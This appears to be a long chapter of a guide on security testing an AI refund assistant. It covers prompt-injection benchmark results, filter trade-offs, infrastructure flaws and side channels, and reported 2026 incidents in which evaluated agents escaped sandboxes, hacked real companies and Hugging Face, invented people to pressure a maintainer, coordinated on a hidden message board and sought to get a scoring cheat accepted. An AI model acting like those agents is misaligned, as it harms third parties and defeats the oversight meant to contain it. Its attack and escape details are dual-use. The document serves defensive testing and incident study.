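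Attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the most robust model, also transferred best. They succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A red team may therefore learn little about a strong model by testing it with attacks that beat weak ones.

Newer benchmarks make it hard to name a safe model. *INFUSE* (October 2026) found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise when a model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed rules were used. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of attacked runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a rate of only 8.4%, but its score on users' own tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an assistant that resists a planted instruction may still fail to do what the user asked.

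The most vulnerable model can also change with the task. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), models attacked one another over several messages. In a July round with 60 contests per model, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked a session secret 38 times, GPT-5.4 14 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 times. Attacks that relied on invented authority, such as a forged change to a reviewer's score, succeeded 47 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. A shop's choice of model might therefore depend on whether it is more worried about exposing customers' addresses or about false approvals.

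A low attack success rate sometimes reflects a weak model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on work that included legal filings and found success rates for indirect attacks from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2. The rate for OSS-120B, an open model, was 30.9%, lower than for the GPT models, because it could handle less text at once and missed some of the planted instructions. It would presumably also miss some of the genuine information a customer gave it.

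How often an attack succeeds also depends on the kind of text planted. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write reports from documents. In 30% of trials, GPT-4o obeyed instructions to override its task, but attempts to make it falsify the report succeeded every time. The shop's summary for staff is a report of this kind, so its testers should plant false facts as well as commands.

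AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark that simulates banking, workplace chat, travel booking and office work. It pairs an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account, and plants the attacker's text in something the agent will read. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, used it to test an automated attacker that gets credit for partial progress and builds on it, for example when an attack gets the agent to take two of the three steps towards the goal. In the workplace-chat tasks, its success rate was 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automated method.

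Zhu and Yang also built a defence that checks each tool call against dangerous sequences found in their own red teaming. It cut the new attack's success rate to 0.0% without harming ordinary tasks, but it had already learned from the kind of attack it then faced. Defences tested only on fixed attacks can look stronger than they are, because real attackers adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines this problem in detail.

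### What a filter adds for the shop

The refund assistant's testers now compare their own defences. They use 200 planted-document trials in each of three conditions and 1,000 ordinary messages. The figures are invented.

| Condition | What the testers count | Result | Rate and 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Unauthorised refund requests by the model | 36 of 200 | 18% (13% to 24%) |
| Filter | Unauthorised refund requests by the model | 8 of 200 | 4% (2% to 8%) |
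| Filter, and the server checks permission | Unauthorised refunds paid | 0 of 200 | 0% (upper bound about 1.5%) |
| Filter, ordinary messages | Messages blocked | 30 of 1,000 | 3% (2% to 4%) |

The 36 requests show that the model often acts on these documents when nothing stops it. Because the testers chose the documents, the results can't be used to estimate how often real customers would succeed.

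With the filter, the number falls to 8, a drop too large to attribute to chance. But if each upload independently has a 4% chance of success, a customer who tries twenty receipts still has a 56% chance of getting at least one request through, down from 98% without the filter.

The zero is a count of payments rather than requests, and its upper bound of 1.5% applies to the filter, model and server together, so it is weak evidence about the server's check. If about eight requests reached the server again, the check blocked them all, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. The testers can learn much more by sending the check hundreds of forbidden requests directly and reading its code. Even a flawless check covers only dates, owners and limits, so a customer who lies about a broken kettle within the return period will pass it.

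Because attacks are rare, the 30 blocked messages may outweigh the filter's benefit. If the shop receives five planted documents for every 1,000 ordinary messages, the filter would prevent 0.7 unauthorised requests on average while blocking 30 honest customers. Once the server checks permission, it would reject the unauthorised requests anyway, so the filter is worth keeping only if it prevents harms the server can't check for, such as a false summary for staff. The shop could also have the filter pass suspect messages to a person instead of blocking them. Either way, somebody should read the 30 blocked messages, because if most came from customers with limited English, the filter is causing one of the three harms in the shop's own plan.

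### Combinations, changing data and hidden components

Testing each part separately can miss a fault that appears only when several parts work together. In one of Microsoft's operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues used prompts in a less common language to discover the application's internal functions. They then planted text that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. No team can try every combination, since ten features already make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Testers can use the map to start with the combinations that link an outsider's text to money or private data.

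The data keeps changing after the test. Staff rewrite help pages, and a programmer may add a gift-message field to the order record without realising that the model will read it. The shop can keep a few dozen planted documents and rerun the tests with them after each change, but it has to add any new field to the map first.

Suppliers' components are harder to test and fix. The company that hosts the model may run its own filter or add instructions that the shop never sees, and it can change either at any time. Copilot's customers, for example, couldn't have fixed EchoLeak themselves. OWASP AI Exchange says that testers should report untested parts as findings. If the hosting company won't say whether it filters the shop's traffic, the testers should note that beside the 8 in 200, because the result may reflect both companies' filters rather than the shop's alone.

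## Assessing the infrastructure that serves the model

The shop's server check blocks forbidden refunds only while the shop controls the server. Someone who can run their own programs on that machine can take the refund tool's credential and send instructions directly to the payment service, without deceiving the model or passing the check.

Most of the work at this layer is penetration testing, which follows a fairly settled order. Testers list the components, check their versions against published vulnerabilities, and find out which ones an outsider can reach. They then test whether a break-in at one component would spread to others and whether usage limits work. Later, they check that the repairs have held. AI adds some unusual components, such as model files that can run code and a service that costs money to run each time an outsider submits a prompt.

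### The inventory

In this invented example, the shop rents its main model but also runs a small open model on its own server to describe customers' photographs. Its inventory has six kinds of entry.

| Kind | At the shop | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Web server; photo server with a rented graphics processor | Software versions, who can reach them, who shares the hardware |
| Model files | The photo model, downloaded from a public site | Exact revision, file format, any code that came with it |
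| Packages | PDF converter, image decoder, model gateway | Installed version and date, including packages that other packages brought in |
| Connectors | Link to the courier's tracking service | Version, and whose data passes through it |
| Credentials | Payment key, model provider's key | What each one permits and which programs can read it |
| Storage | Help-page index, receipts, conversations, backups | Who can read it and when the shop deletes it |

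Testers should build this list from the running machines, because design documents rarely mention the packages that other packages install. The list has to include exact version numbers, as a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM shows. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that lets an application call models from many providers. On March 24, an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers' own report, the versions stayed up for about 40 minutes. They contained a program that collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. The maintainers believe the break-in began with Trivy, a security scanner in their release process.

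Anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version while the malicious release was available could have received it. This included people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because other packages install it automatically. Users of the official Docker image, which bundles the program with what it needs to run, were not affected because the image pins its packages to exact versions. The maintainers told affected users to replace every secret on the machine and announced a clean release, 1.83.0, on March 30. The shop could decide within minutes whether to replace its payment key if its inventory recorded versions and installation dates, but not if it listed only "LiteLLM".

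The clean release still had a serious flaw. *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, from OX Security, a company that sells security products, describes how a logged-in LiteLLM user could add a tool connector whose settings ran any command on the host. Stable release 1.83.7 fixed the flaw, so a company that had upgraded only to 1.83.0 was still vulnerable.

### Model files and the servers that load them

A model file in pickle, Python's traditional format for saving objects, can contain instructions that run when the file loads. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and labels, which removes this danger from the parameters. But models with unusual designs often come with Python code that the loading software needs, and a safe parameter format doesn't protect against malicious instructions in that code.

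vLLM is a widely used inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests to it. It has a setting that decides whether it may run code supplied with a model, and this setting has failed at least four times:

- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, concerns a weakness first catalogued in 2025. Loading a malicious model could run commands on the machine.
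- From version 0.10.1 until 0.14.0, vLLM ran a model's code at startup without consulting the setting, according to NixOS, which tracks flaws in the packages it distributes.
- From 0.10.1 until 0.18.0, two parts of the program switched the setting on even when the operator had switched it off. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the details.
- Before 0.22.0, a weak check let an attacker run code on a server by publishing a malicious model. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) dates from June 22.

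A tester who only checked that the setting was switched off in the configuration file would have missed all four. It is better to test the behaviour. On a dedicated machine, the testers load a harmless model of their own whose code only writes a line to a log. If the line appears with the setting off, the setting has failed to stop the code from running.

The shop can also rely less on the setting by copying one reviewed revision of the photo model into its own storage, recording a checksum (a short value that changes if the file does), and letting the server load only that copy. An attacker would then have to alter the shop's copy rather than a page on a public site. The checksum shows only that the file hasn't changed since the review, so reviewers still have to inspect the code. Neither the checksum nor the code review would find a backdoor in the parameters, which contain no code to inspect.

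Inference servers also have flaws in how they handle requests. From version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, vLLM's error message for an invalid image revealed a memory address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, this made a second flaw, in an image-decoding library, much easier to exploit, and together they could let an attacker run programs on the server. The software company GitLab adds in its own advisory database that the attack needed no login but worked only on servers offering a video model.

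Suppose the photo server runs version 0.14.0. A version check flags it at once, but the server handles still pictures and no video, so the shop has time to test the update before installing it. The shop should still install the update, because a programmer who adds a video model next year probably won't look up an advisory from February.

Who can reach the inference server matters as much as which version it runs. Testers try to reach it from the internet, the office network and the machine that runs the chat window, since only the application needs to send it requests. In vLLM 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, anyone with access to one interface could crash the server and perhaps run programs on it, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*. Closing that interface to outsiders would have greatly reduced the danger even before anyone knew about the flaw.

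### Containing a break-in

The outdated FFmpeg package in Microsoft's case allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. The attack is useful because machines on an internal network often trust requests from the network's own servers. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned the services behind the video application, uploaded a specially made file, and checked the replies for details of internal resources. They classed the impact as unauthorised privilege escalation because an outsider could gain access meant for the service.

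Microsoft's two fixes serve different purposes, so testers have to check them separately. Updating the package removes a known flaw, while isolating it from the network limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. Uploading the original file again after the update will show that the file no longer works, but not whether the administrators isolated the package. To test the isolation, somebody has to try to connect to an internal address from inside the environment and confirm that the connection fails.

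The shop's equivalent of the video service is the converter that turns PDF receipts into text. It only needs to read one file and return its text, so it has no reason to contact the payment service. The testers can prove in five minutes that the converter can't connect to that service.

The red team also checks privileges by working out what an attacker could steal through each program. Logged in as the model gateway, they list every secret it can read. The gateway needs the model provider's key, but if it can also read the payment key, a malicious package like the one in March would take both. OWASP AI Exchange also advises testing whether an agent can suppress or alter its own logs. If the account that runs the refund assistant can delete log entries, an attacker who controls it can hide what happened.

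Some applications run code that a model has just written. Suppose the shop's staff can ask the assistant for refund totals by product, and the model writes a short script that the server executes. Since planted text can influence the model, the testers should treat the script as if an attacker had written it. They don't need the model for this. They put their own harmless scripts into the sandbox, the closed environment where such code runs, and each script tries something the sandbox should prevent:

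- reading a file outside its folder
- finding a credential
- opening a network connection
- running past the time limit
- reading what the previous employee's script left behind

A sandbox that starts fresh for every script deals with the last of these, though it is slower.

A model's output can also be executed as code where nobody intended it. OWASP's checklist for this layer mentions system commands, file paths and templates. If the application puts a file name written by the model into a command, the server may execute part of the name. The long-established fix is to pass the name as data and accept only names that match a strict pattern.

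### Keeping customers apart

Infrastructure can also leak one customer's data to another without a break-in. Many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of its official TypeScript software kit could send one client's results to another. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* lists the affected versions, and Docker's *CVE-2026-25536* reproduces the maintainers' explanation.

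Each client numbers its messages from zero. If a developer let many clients share one connection object on the server, two clients could be waiting for a reply to message 3 at once, and the server might send one client's reply to the other. Creating a new object for every request avoided this problem. At the shop, the flaw could have shown one customer another's delivery address, even without an attacker or any odd behaviour by the model.

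The application test, which puts a distinctive phrase in each of two accounts, would find this only if both accounts repeatedly looked up parcels at the same time.

The fix in version 1.26.0 makes the server report an error where it would previously have sent data to the wrong client. With the fix installed, a service that shares objects between clients stops leaking data but may begin to fail until its programmers change how they use the kit.

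Other packages can also depend on the kit, so searching the shop's own code for it is not enough. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warns that the mcp-handler package accepted the flawed versions until release 1.1.0. The Python kit has had different problems. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*, affected versions followed a redirect to any other server and could send a credential with the request. The testers can check the courier connector for this by pointing it at a fake tracking service that redirects to a second machine they control.

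Retrieval usually depends on a vector database. It stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and finds passages whose embeddings are close to that of the question. Testers bypass the application and query the database with different users' credentials to see whether the database itself enforces any access rules. They also take a backup and try to recover the original text from the embeddings, as OWASP AI Exchange suggests. Administrators may assume the embeddings are harmless and store the backup less securely than the documents. If testers can recover recognisable sentences, the backup needs the same protection as the documents.

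Shared accelerators are harder to test. Accelerators are the processors, mostly GPUs, that do a model's arithmetic, and a provider may serve many customers from one machine. To save work, the server often keeps intermediate results for text it has recently processed. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier research by Zheng and colleagues that exploited these stored results. An attacker on the same machine sends guesses and times the replies. An unusually quick reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same or similar text.

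The shop could test its own photo server by sending an unusual phrase from one account, then using a second account to time the server's responses to that phrase and a new one, many times each. A consistent difference means the accounts share stored results. The shop can fix this by keeping a separate store for each customer, though this makes responses somewhat slower. On a rented service, the same test can reveal a leak but can hardly rule one out, because the two accounts may have reached different machines.

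### What encrypted answers reveal

An eavesdropper can learn the length of each token in an assistant's reply without breaking the encryption. Assistants usually send each token as soon as the model produces it, which makes the reply appear word by word. Encryption hides the token's content but adds only a constant amount to its size, so anyone who records the traffic can work out the token's length.

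*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) showed how much of an assistant's reply can be recovered from its token lengths. Lengths alone leave too many possibilities, since a sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. But assistants write in a predictable style, which makes some completions much more likely than others. Using sample replies from the target assistant, the researchers trained one language model to infer the opening sentence from the lengths and another to infer the sentences that followed. They accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%. Services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic were among those vulnerable at the time. The flaw was in how the services transmitted text, so safety training could not have fixed it.

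Two remedies are padding, which adds a random amount of meaningless text to each message, and batching, which sends several tokens together, but neither removes the leak. McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, trained software to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages. On 17 of 28 models, it scored above 98% on a scale where they put guessing at 50%. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft added padding. In a test on one model, padding cut the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical for now.

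McDonald and Bar Or project that, for those 17 models, an eavesdropper looking for one such conversation among 10,000 others could find 5% to 20% of them with no false alarms, though they recommend a conservative reading. Caution is warranted because the experiment used at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model. Even if the software had wrongly flagged none of them, the 3/n bound allows a false alarm rate of about 0.026%, or 2.6 in every 10,000 conversations. An eavesdropper who caught 20% of the real cases could then be flagging about thirteen innocent conversations for each real one. A list that short might still be quite useful to a government that wanted to know who was asking about a forbidden subject.

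Network traffic can still reveal which model is running and what kind of prompt it received. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on their own server and gave a classifier only the sizes, directions and timing of packets. It identified the model 97.7% of the time and which of six kinds of prompt was used 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The conditions favoured the eavesdropper because the classifier had been trained on traffic from every candidate model. Because the researchers set up the server themselves, the results also don't show how well commercial services' defences work.

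This is a minor risk for a refund assistant, since few people care who is complaining about a purchase. It is more serious for a clinic or a law firm. Any customer can test for it by recording the traffic of their own account and checking whether packet sizes follow the lengths of the words. The recording needs to cover the connection to the user's browser, because the provider's padding protects only the connection between the provider and the shop. If the shop's server removes the padding and passes the tokens on one by one, their lengths are visible again on the way to the browser.

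### A bill of $1,440 a day

OWASP's Guide uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks meant only to waste the owner's money. Suppose each request to the refund assistant costs the shop $0.05, and one account sends 20 requests a minute around the clock. The shop then pays $1 a minute, or $1,440 a day. Nothing stops working, and each request may look like an ordinary question about returns.

Whether anything stops this depends on which limits the shop has. The settings here are invented.

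| Limit | Setting | Effect on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute, per account | 30 | None, because 20 is below it |
| Length of each request | 4,000 tokens | Keeps the price near $0.05, but the day still costs $1,440 |
| Spending per day, per account | $2 | Stops it after 40 requests, or two minutes |
| Spending per day, whole shop | $500 | Stops it after more than eight hours, along with every other customer |
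| Warning about the monthly bill | $10,000 | Sends an email after about seven days |

The daily spending limit for each account is the one that should stop the attack. An honest customer who needs 15 messages to settle a refund costs $0.75, so a $2 limit allows a much longer conversation. The limit should count money or tokens rather than requests, because a customer who uploads very large receipts could make each request cost ten times as much. The shop has to enforce the limit on its own server, because the model provider sees one key for the whole shop and can't tell customers apart.

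The testers can keep the test inexpensive by lowering the spending limit to $0.20 on a copy of the assistant. They confirm that the fifth request fails, then send 50 requests at once. If the software adds up costs only after each reply arrives, all 50 may get through, and the account spends $2.50 against a limit of $0.20. Reserving the expected cost before sending each request fixes this. The testers also check whether logging out resets the total and whether one message can set off a long chain of model calls. An agent that keeps repeating a failed order search can spend a lot on a single message, so it needs a maximum number of steps.

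An attacker with 250 accounts could still spend $500 of the shop's budget in two minutes and reach the limit for the whole shop. If reaching that limit switches the assistant off, every customer who needs help with a broken kettle loses access to it. It would be better to send people to a plain web form and alert the staff. The shop can also refuse to start the assistant for an account with no orders, since there is nothing to refund.

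### Components that belong to somebody else

The shop can authorise attacks only on what it controls. Renting a service gives the shop the right to use it, and the contract may specify separately what the shop is allowed to test.

| Who runs the component | What the shop can test | What it has to take on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Everything | Nothing |
| A cloud company that rents it a machine | Its own software, accounts and network rules, within the company's testing rules | The hardware and the separation from other customers |
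| A model provider, through an API | Its own keys, spending limits and traffic, if the terms allow it | Server software, shared caches, updates, staff access |
| The payment and courier companies | How its own software handles their replies, using a fake service | Everything behind their interfaces |

Even on a rented machine, a test that floods the network may slow service for other customers, so the testers should get written permission for any test that creates a heavy load. If they come across another customer's data, they should stop and report it, because the shop had no authority to let them read it.

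For the last column, a customer can ask for a summary of an independent penetration test, with its date and scope, and for an auditor's report on how the provider's security controls worked over a stated period. These documents are useful but general, and a provider can pass an audit and still run a flawed inference server the following month. Specific questions tend to get more informative answers, so the shop might ask how quickly the provider installs urgent fixes on its inference servers, whether customers share caches or accelerators, whether the provider pads or batches streamed replies, and how soon it tells customers about a break-in.

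A small shop may get only the provider's standard documents, even if it asks for more. It can then list the unanswered questions as untested and send the provider less data. For example, the model can judge a refund without the customer's name and street address. The shop's software can remove these details before sending each request, so that a thief who breaches the provider can't get them from the requests.

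### Why the assessment ages

Suppose the shop updated its photo server to vLLM 0.14.1 in February 2026 and its testers found nothing wrong. By the end of June, the public record listed two more ways for a malicious model to run code on the unchanged server, fixed in vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.22.0. The February test wasn't careless, since both flaws became public after it.

Each update may add a flaw or undo a setting, and the malicious LiteLLM versions reached people who installed the latest release. Failing to update is also risky, as with the old FFmpeg, which was dangerous because nobody had replaced it. A sensible compromise is to pin every version, read the advisories weekly, and wait a short time before updating, unless attackers are already using a flaw that the update fixes. Companies that get their software through a distributor may have to wait longer. Red Hat, which sells its own packaged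 version of vLLM, was still adding security notices to the record of the February image flaw on June 29.

A repair can also be lost if an administrator updates the running converter but not the stored image from which the shop builds new machines, because the next restart brings the old version back. The testers should therefore restart the service before they retest it, then read the version from the running program. They should also practise a rollback, in which the shop returns to an earlier release after a failed update, since that may restore a flaw.

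Much of this can run automatically every night: the version check, the scan from outside, the forbidden connection from the converter, the parcel lookups from two accounts, and the fifth request against a $0.20 limit. People have to reassess the infrastructure when its structure changes, for example when the shop adds a connector or moves the photo model to another cloud. The provider's changes are the hardest to notice. The shop's nightly tests can detect some of them, such as streamed replies that have lost their padding, but a new arrangement for sharing accelerators would probably be invisible to customers.

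## Keeping the test from harming real systems

A tester who scans the shop's photo server chooses every command and can stop at any time. An agent under test chooses some of its own actions, and may take some that nobody planned. If its environment has internet access, those actions can affect people who never agreed to a test.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed cases of this. The best documented cases are from cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a practice target. The testers had switched off the filters that normally stop people from using the model for hacking, to measure what it could do without them. A refund assistant is far less likely to attack anybody, but some of the same mistakes could let its test copy pay out real money or email real customers.

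### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test whether its agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but could fetch software packages from an internal service. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that agents got out through previously unknown flaws in that service and reached the internet on July 8. From July 11 to 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and copied credentials and private code. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

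OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on the package service and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the package service. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about in a rebuilt version, and let the evaluations resume on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day, because they still had the same tasks and the same reasons to look for other routes.

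Many of those tasks may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of the reason may be that agents spend longer on hard tasks, since OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

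OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated separately and emphasised the agents' efforts to get a cheat accepted. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. If this is right, keeping the answers off the internet wouldn't have removed the incentive to break out. The investigators' account is probably incomplete, because about 1,200 agents were involved and, according to the text that beSpacific (2026) reposted, three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices.

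### Anthropic's incidents and a later correction

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve secret information from a practice machine. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access. But it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

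In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. The model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real.

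Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a programme of 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in. But the risk wasn't spread evenly, since four of the six runs used the scenario with the unlucky name.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later withdrew that reading, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and strengthened the signs that the internet was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because that model continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the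 incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection.

The later assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The original search had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already criticised Anthropic in a letter because an incident in April went unnoticed for about three months.

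### AISI's 122 runs and two more cases

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they could reach it without breaking out of the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on an alert person.

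Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere because the runs weren't independent. One agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed, so the misbehaviour can't be explained only by the prompts that wrongly implied the challenge had no permitted solution.

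Two other disclosures resemble Anthropic's. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in one of its capture-the-flag tests. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the internet was open by mistake and that the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that this case and AISI's were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Meta's case also began with a misconfiguration by an outside testing company, which let a model under development hack a third party's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on the congressman's website.

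The three best-documented cases had different configuration faults, but in all three the prompt set no clear limits and nobody stepped in early enough.

| Test | Configuration | Observation | Stated limits of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct internet access, but a shared service offered a way out | Alerts came, but staff let the runs continue | A short, general prompt, and many tasks that no model had solved |
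| Anthropic, with Irregular | Internet open by mistake | Reviews of a sample of transcripts missed the incidents for months | A false statement that there was no internet, and no list of permitted systems |
| AISI | Internet open on purpose | General security monitoring raised an alert about three days after the behaviour began | No instruction against targeting real people, and some misleading prompts |

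### Rules of engagement for an agent

Written permission should name the systems, the dates and the people who will run the test. It doesn't cover anything else that an AI agent running the test reaches. Written permission may be enough to keep a human tester within bounds, but an agent needs the limits in its prompt and barriers that still work if it ignores those limits.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The prompt must list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic wants the boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A false claim gives the model a reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. Clear limits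 seem to help with some models. When researchers added clues to the transcript that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

Each run should have its own credentials, which work only on the test system. Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one login to the package service, and agents used it to set up their message board. Separate logins also make it easier to trace an action to a run and keep the runs independent.

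Testers should check the network limits before every evaluation, because a setting may not work as labelled. Under Anthropic's rules, the only outside connection should normally be to the model itself, with the keys for that connection stored outside the sandbox. Before the real runs, testers have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. They do this without internet access, under close supervision, and ideally inside a second sandbox. They also confirm that each task has a permitted solution.

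During the run, a monitor that has the agreed scope should watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. Monitoring the reasoning alone isn't enough. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it worked this out after learning what to look for.

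An alert is of little use unless somebody has the authority to stop the run and a rule for when to do it. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But in June, the evaluation continued because nobody had decided that it should stop. OpenAI's new rule will probably interrupt some harmless tests, but that matters little compared with another incident like the one in July.

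Outsiders also need a way to reach the testers. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. A published contact address can shorten such confusion, but only if the victim notices the intrusion and can tell where it came from. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

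### What the organisations changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day its review found suspicious transcripts. The internal evaluations restarted after a short pause, with stronger isolation and a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. The external ones had resumed by August 31 under the new rules, which Anthropic says it also follows. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review.

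OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, so that a single flaw shouldn't be enough to let the code escape. It is also building a tool to stop a whole class of evaluations at once. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber tests, and its testers will have to justify internet access each time.

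The companies still control most of what the public learns about such cases. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or at least review the most serious ones. Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

### A realistic environment or a closed one

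AISI had a sensible reason for allowing internet access. Human attackers can download tools and look things up, so a test without internet access may understate what a model could do. An artificial environment may also give the model clues that it is being tested.

Closing the network can cause trouble if the environment lacks something the task requires. The first message that OpenAI's agents left for one another, in May, was a request for a file they needed for their task but couldn't reach. A closed environment should therefore contain copies of everything the agent needs for its task, or fake services that return realistic replies.

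Realistic test environments also make accidental internet access more dangerous. Practice networks often imitate real companies in detail, so a model that reaches the internet may find little that looks out of place. Anthropic thinks its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably right for its own cases, but OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to be isolated too. A sandbox's isolation also depends on the security of every service it can reach.

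How much realism a test needs depends on its purpose. A team measuring a model's hacking ability has to remove the safeguards and make up for them with stronger containment. A team testing a finished product should keep its safeguards on, because customers will use it that way. Keeping them on is also safer. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production prompt and software could cut the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level.

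A closed environment seems the right default for both teams, because testers can add anything important it leaves out and run the test again, but they can't undo a break-in at another company.

### A check list for the shop's test copy

The refund assistant doesn't need the open internet, so the shop loses very little by closing the network. The most likely accident is more ordinary than anything that happened in July. Somebody builds the test copy from a backup of the live system, the backup includes a working payment key, and the "fake" refunds go to real customers. The shop's list, invented like the rest of the example, covers that accident and the less likely ones.

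| Check | Done when |
|---|---|
| Permission | The owner has signed a page naming the copy, the two testers and the ten days, and the cloud company and model provider allow the tests |
| Targets | The page lists the copy and its invented customer accounts as the only targets, and puts the live shop, the payment company and the courier off limits |
| Names | All invented websites and email addresses end in ".example", an ending that nobody can register |
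| Credentials | The copy has its own keys, and a search of its files and database finds no live ones |
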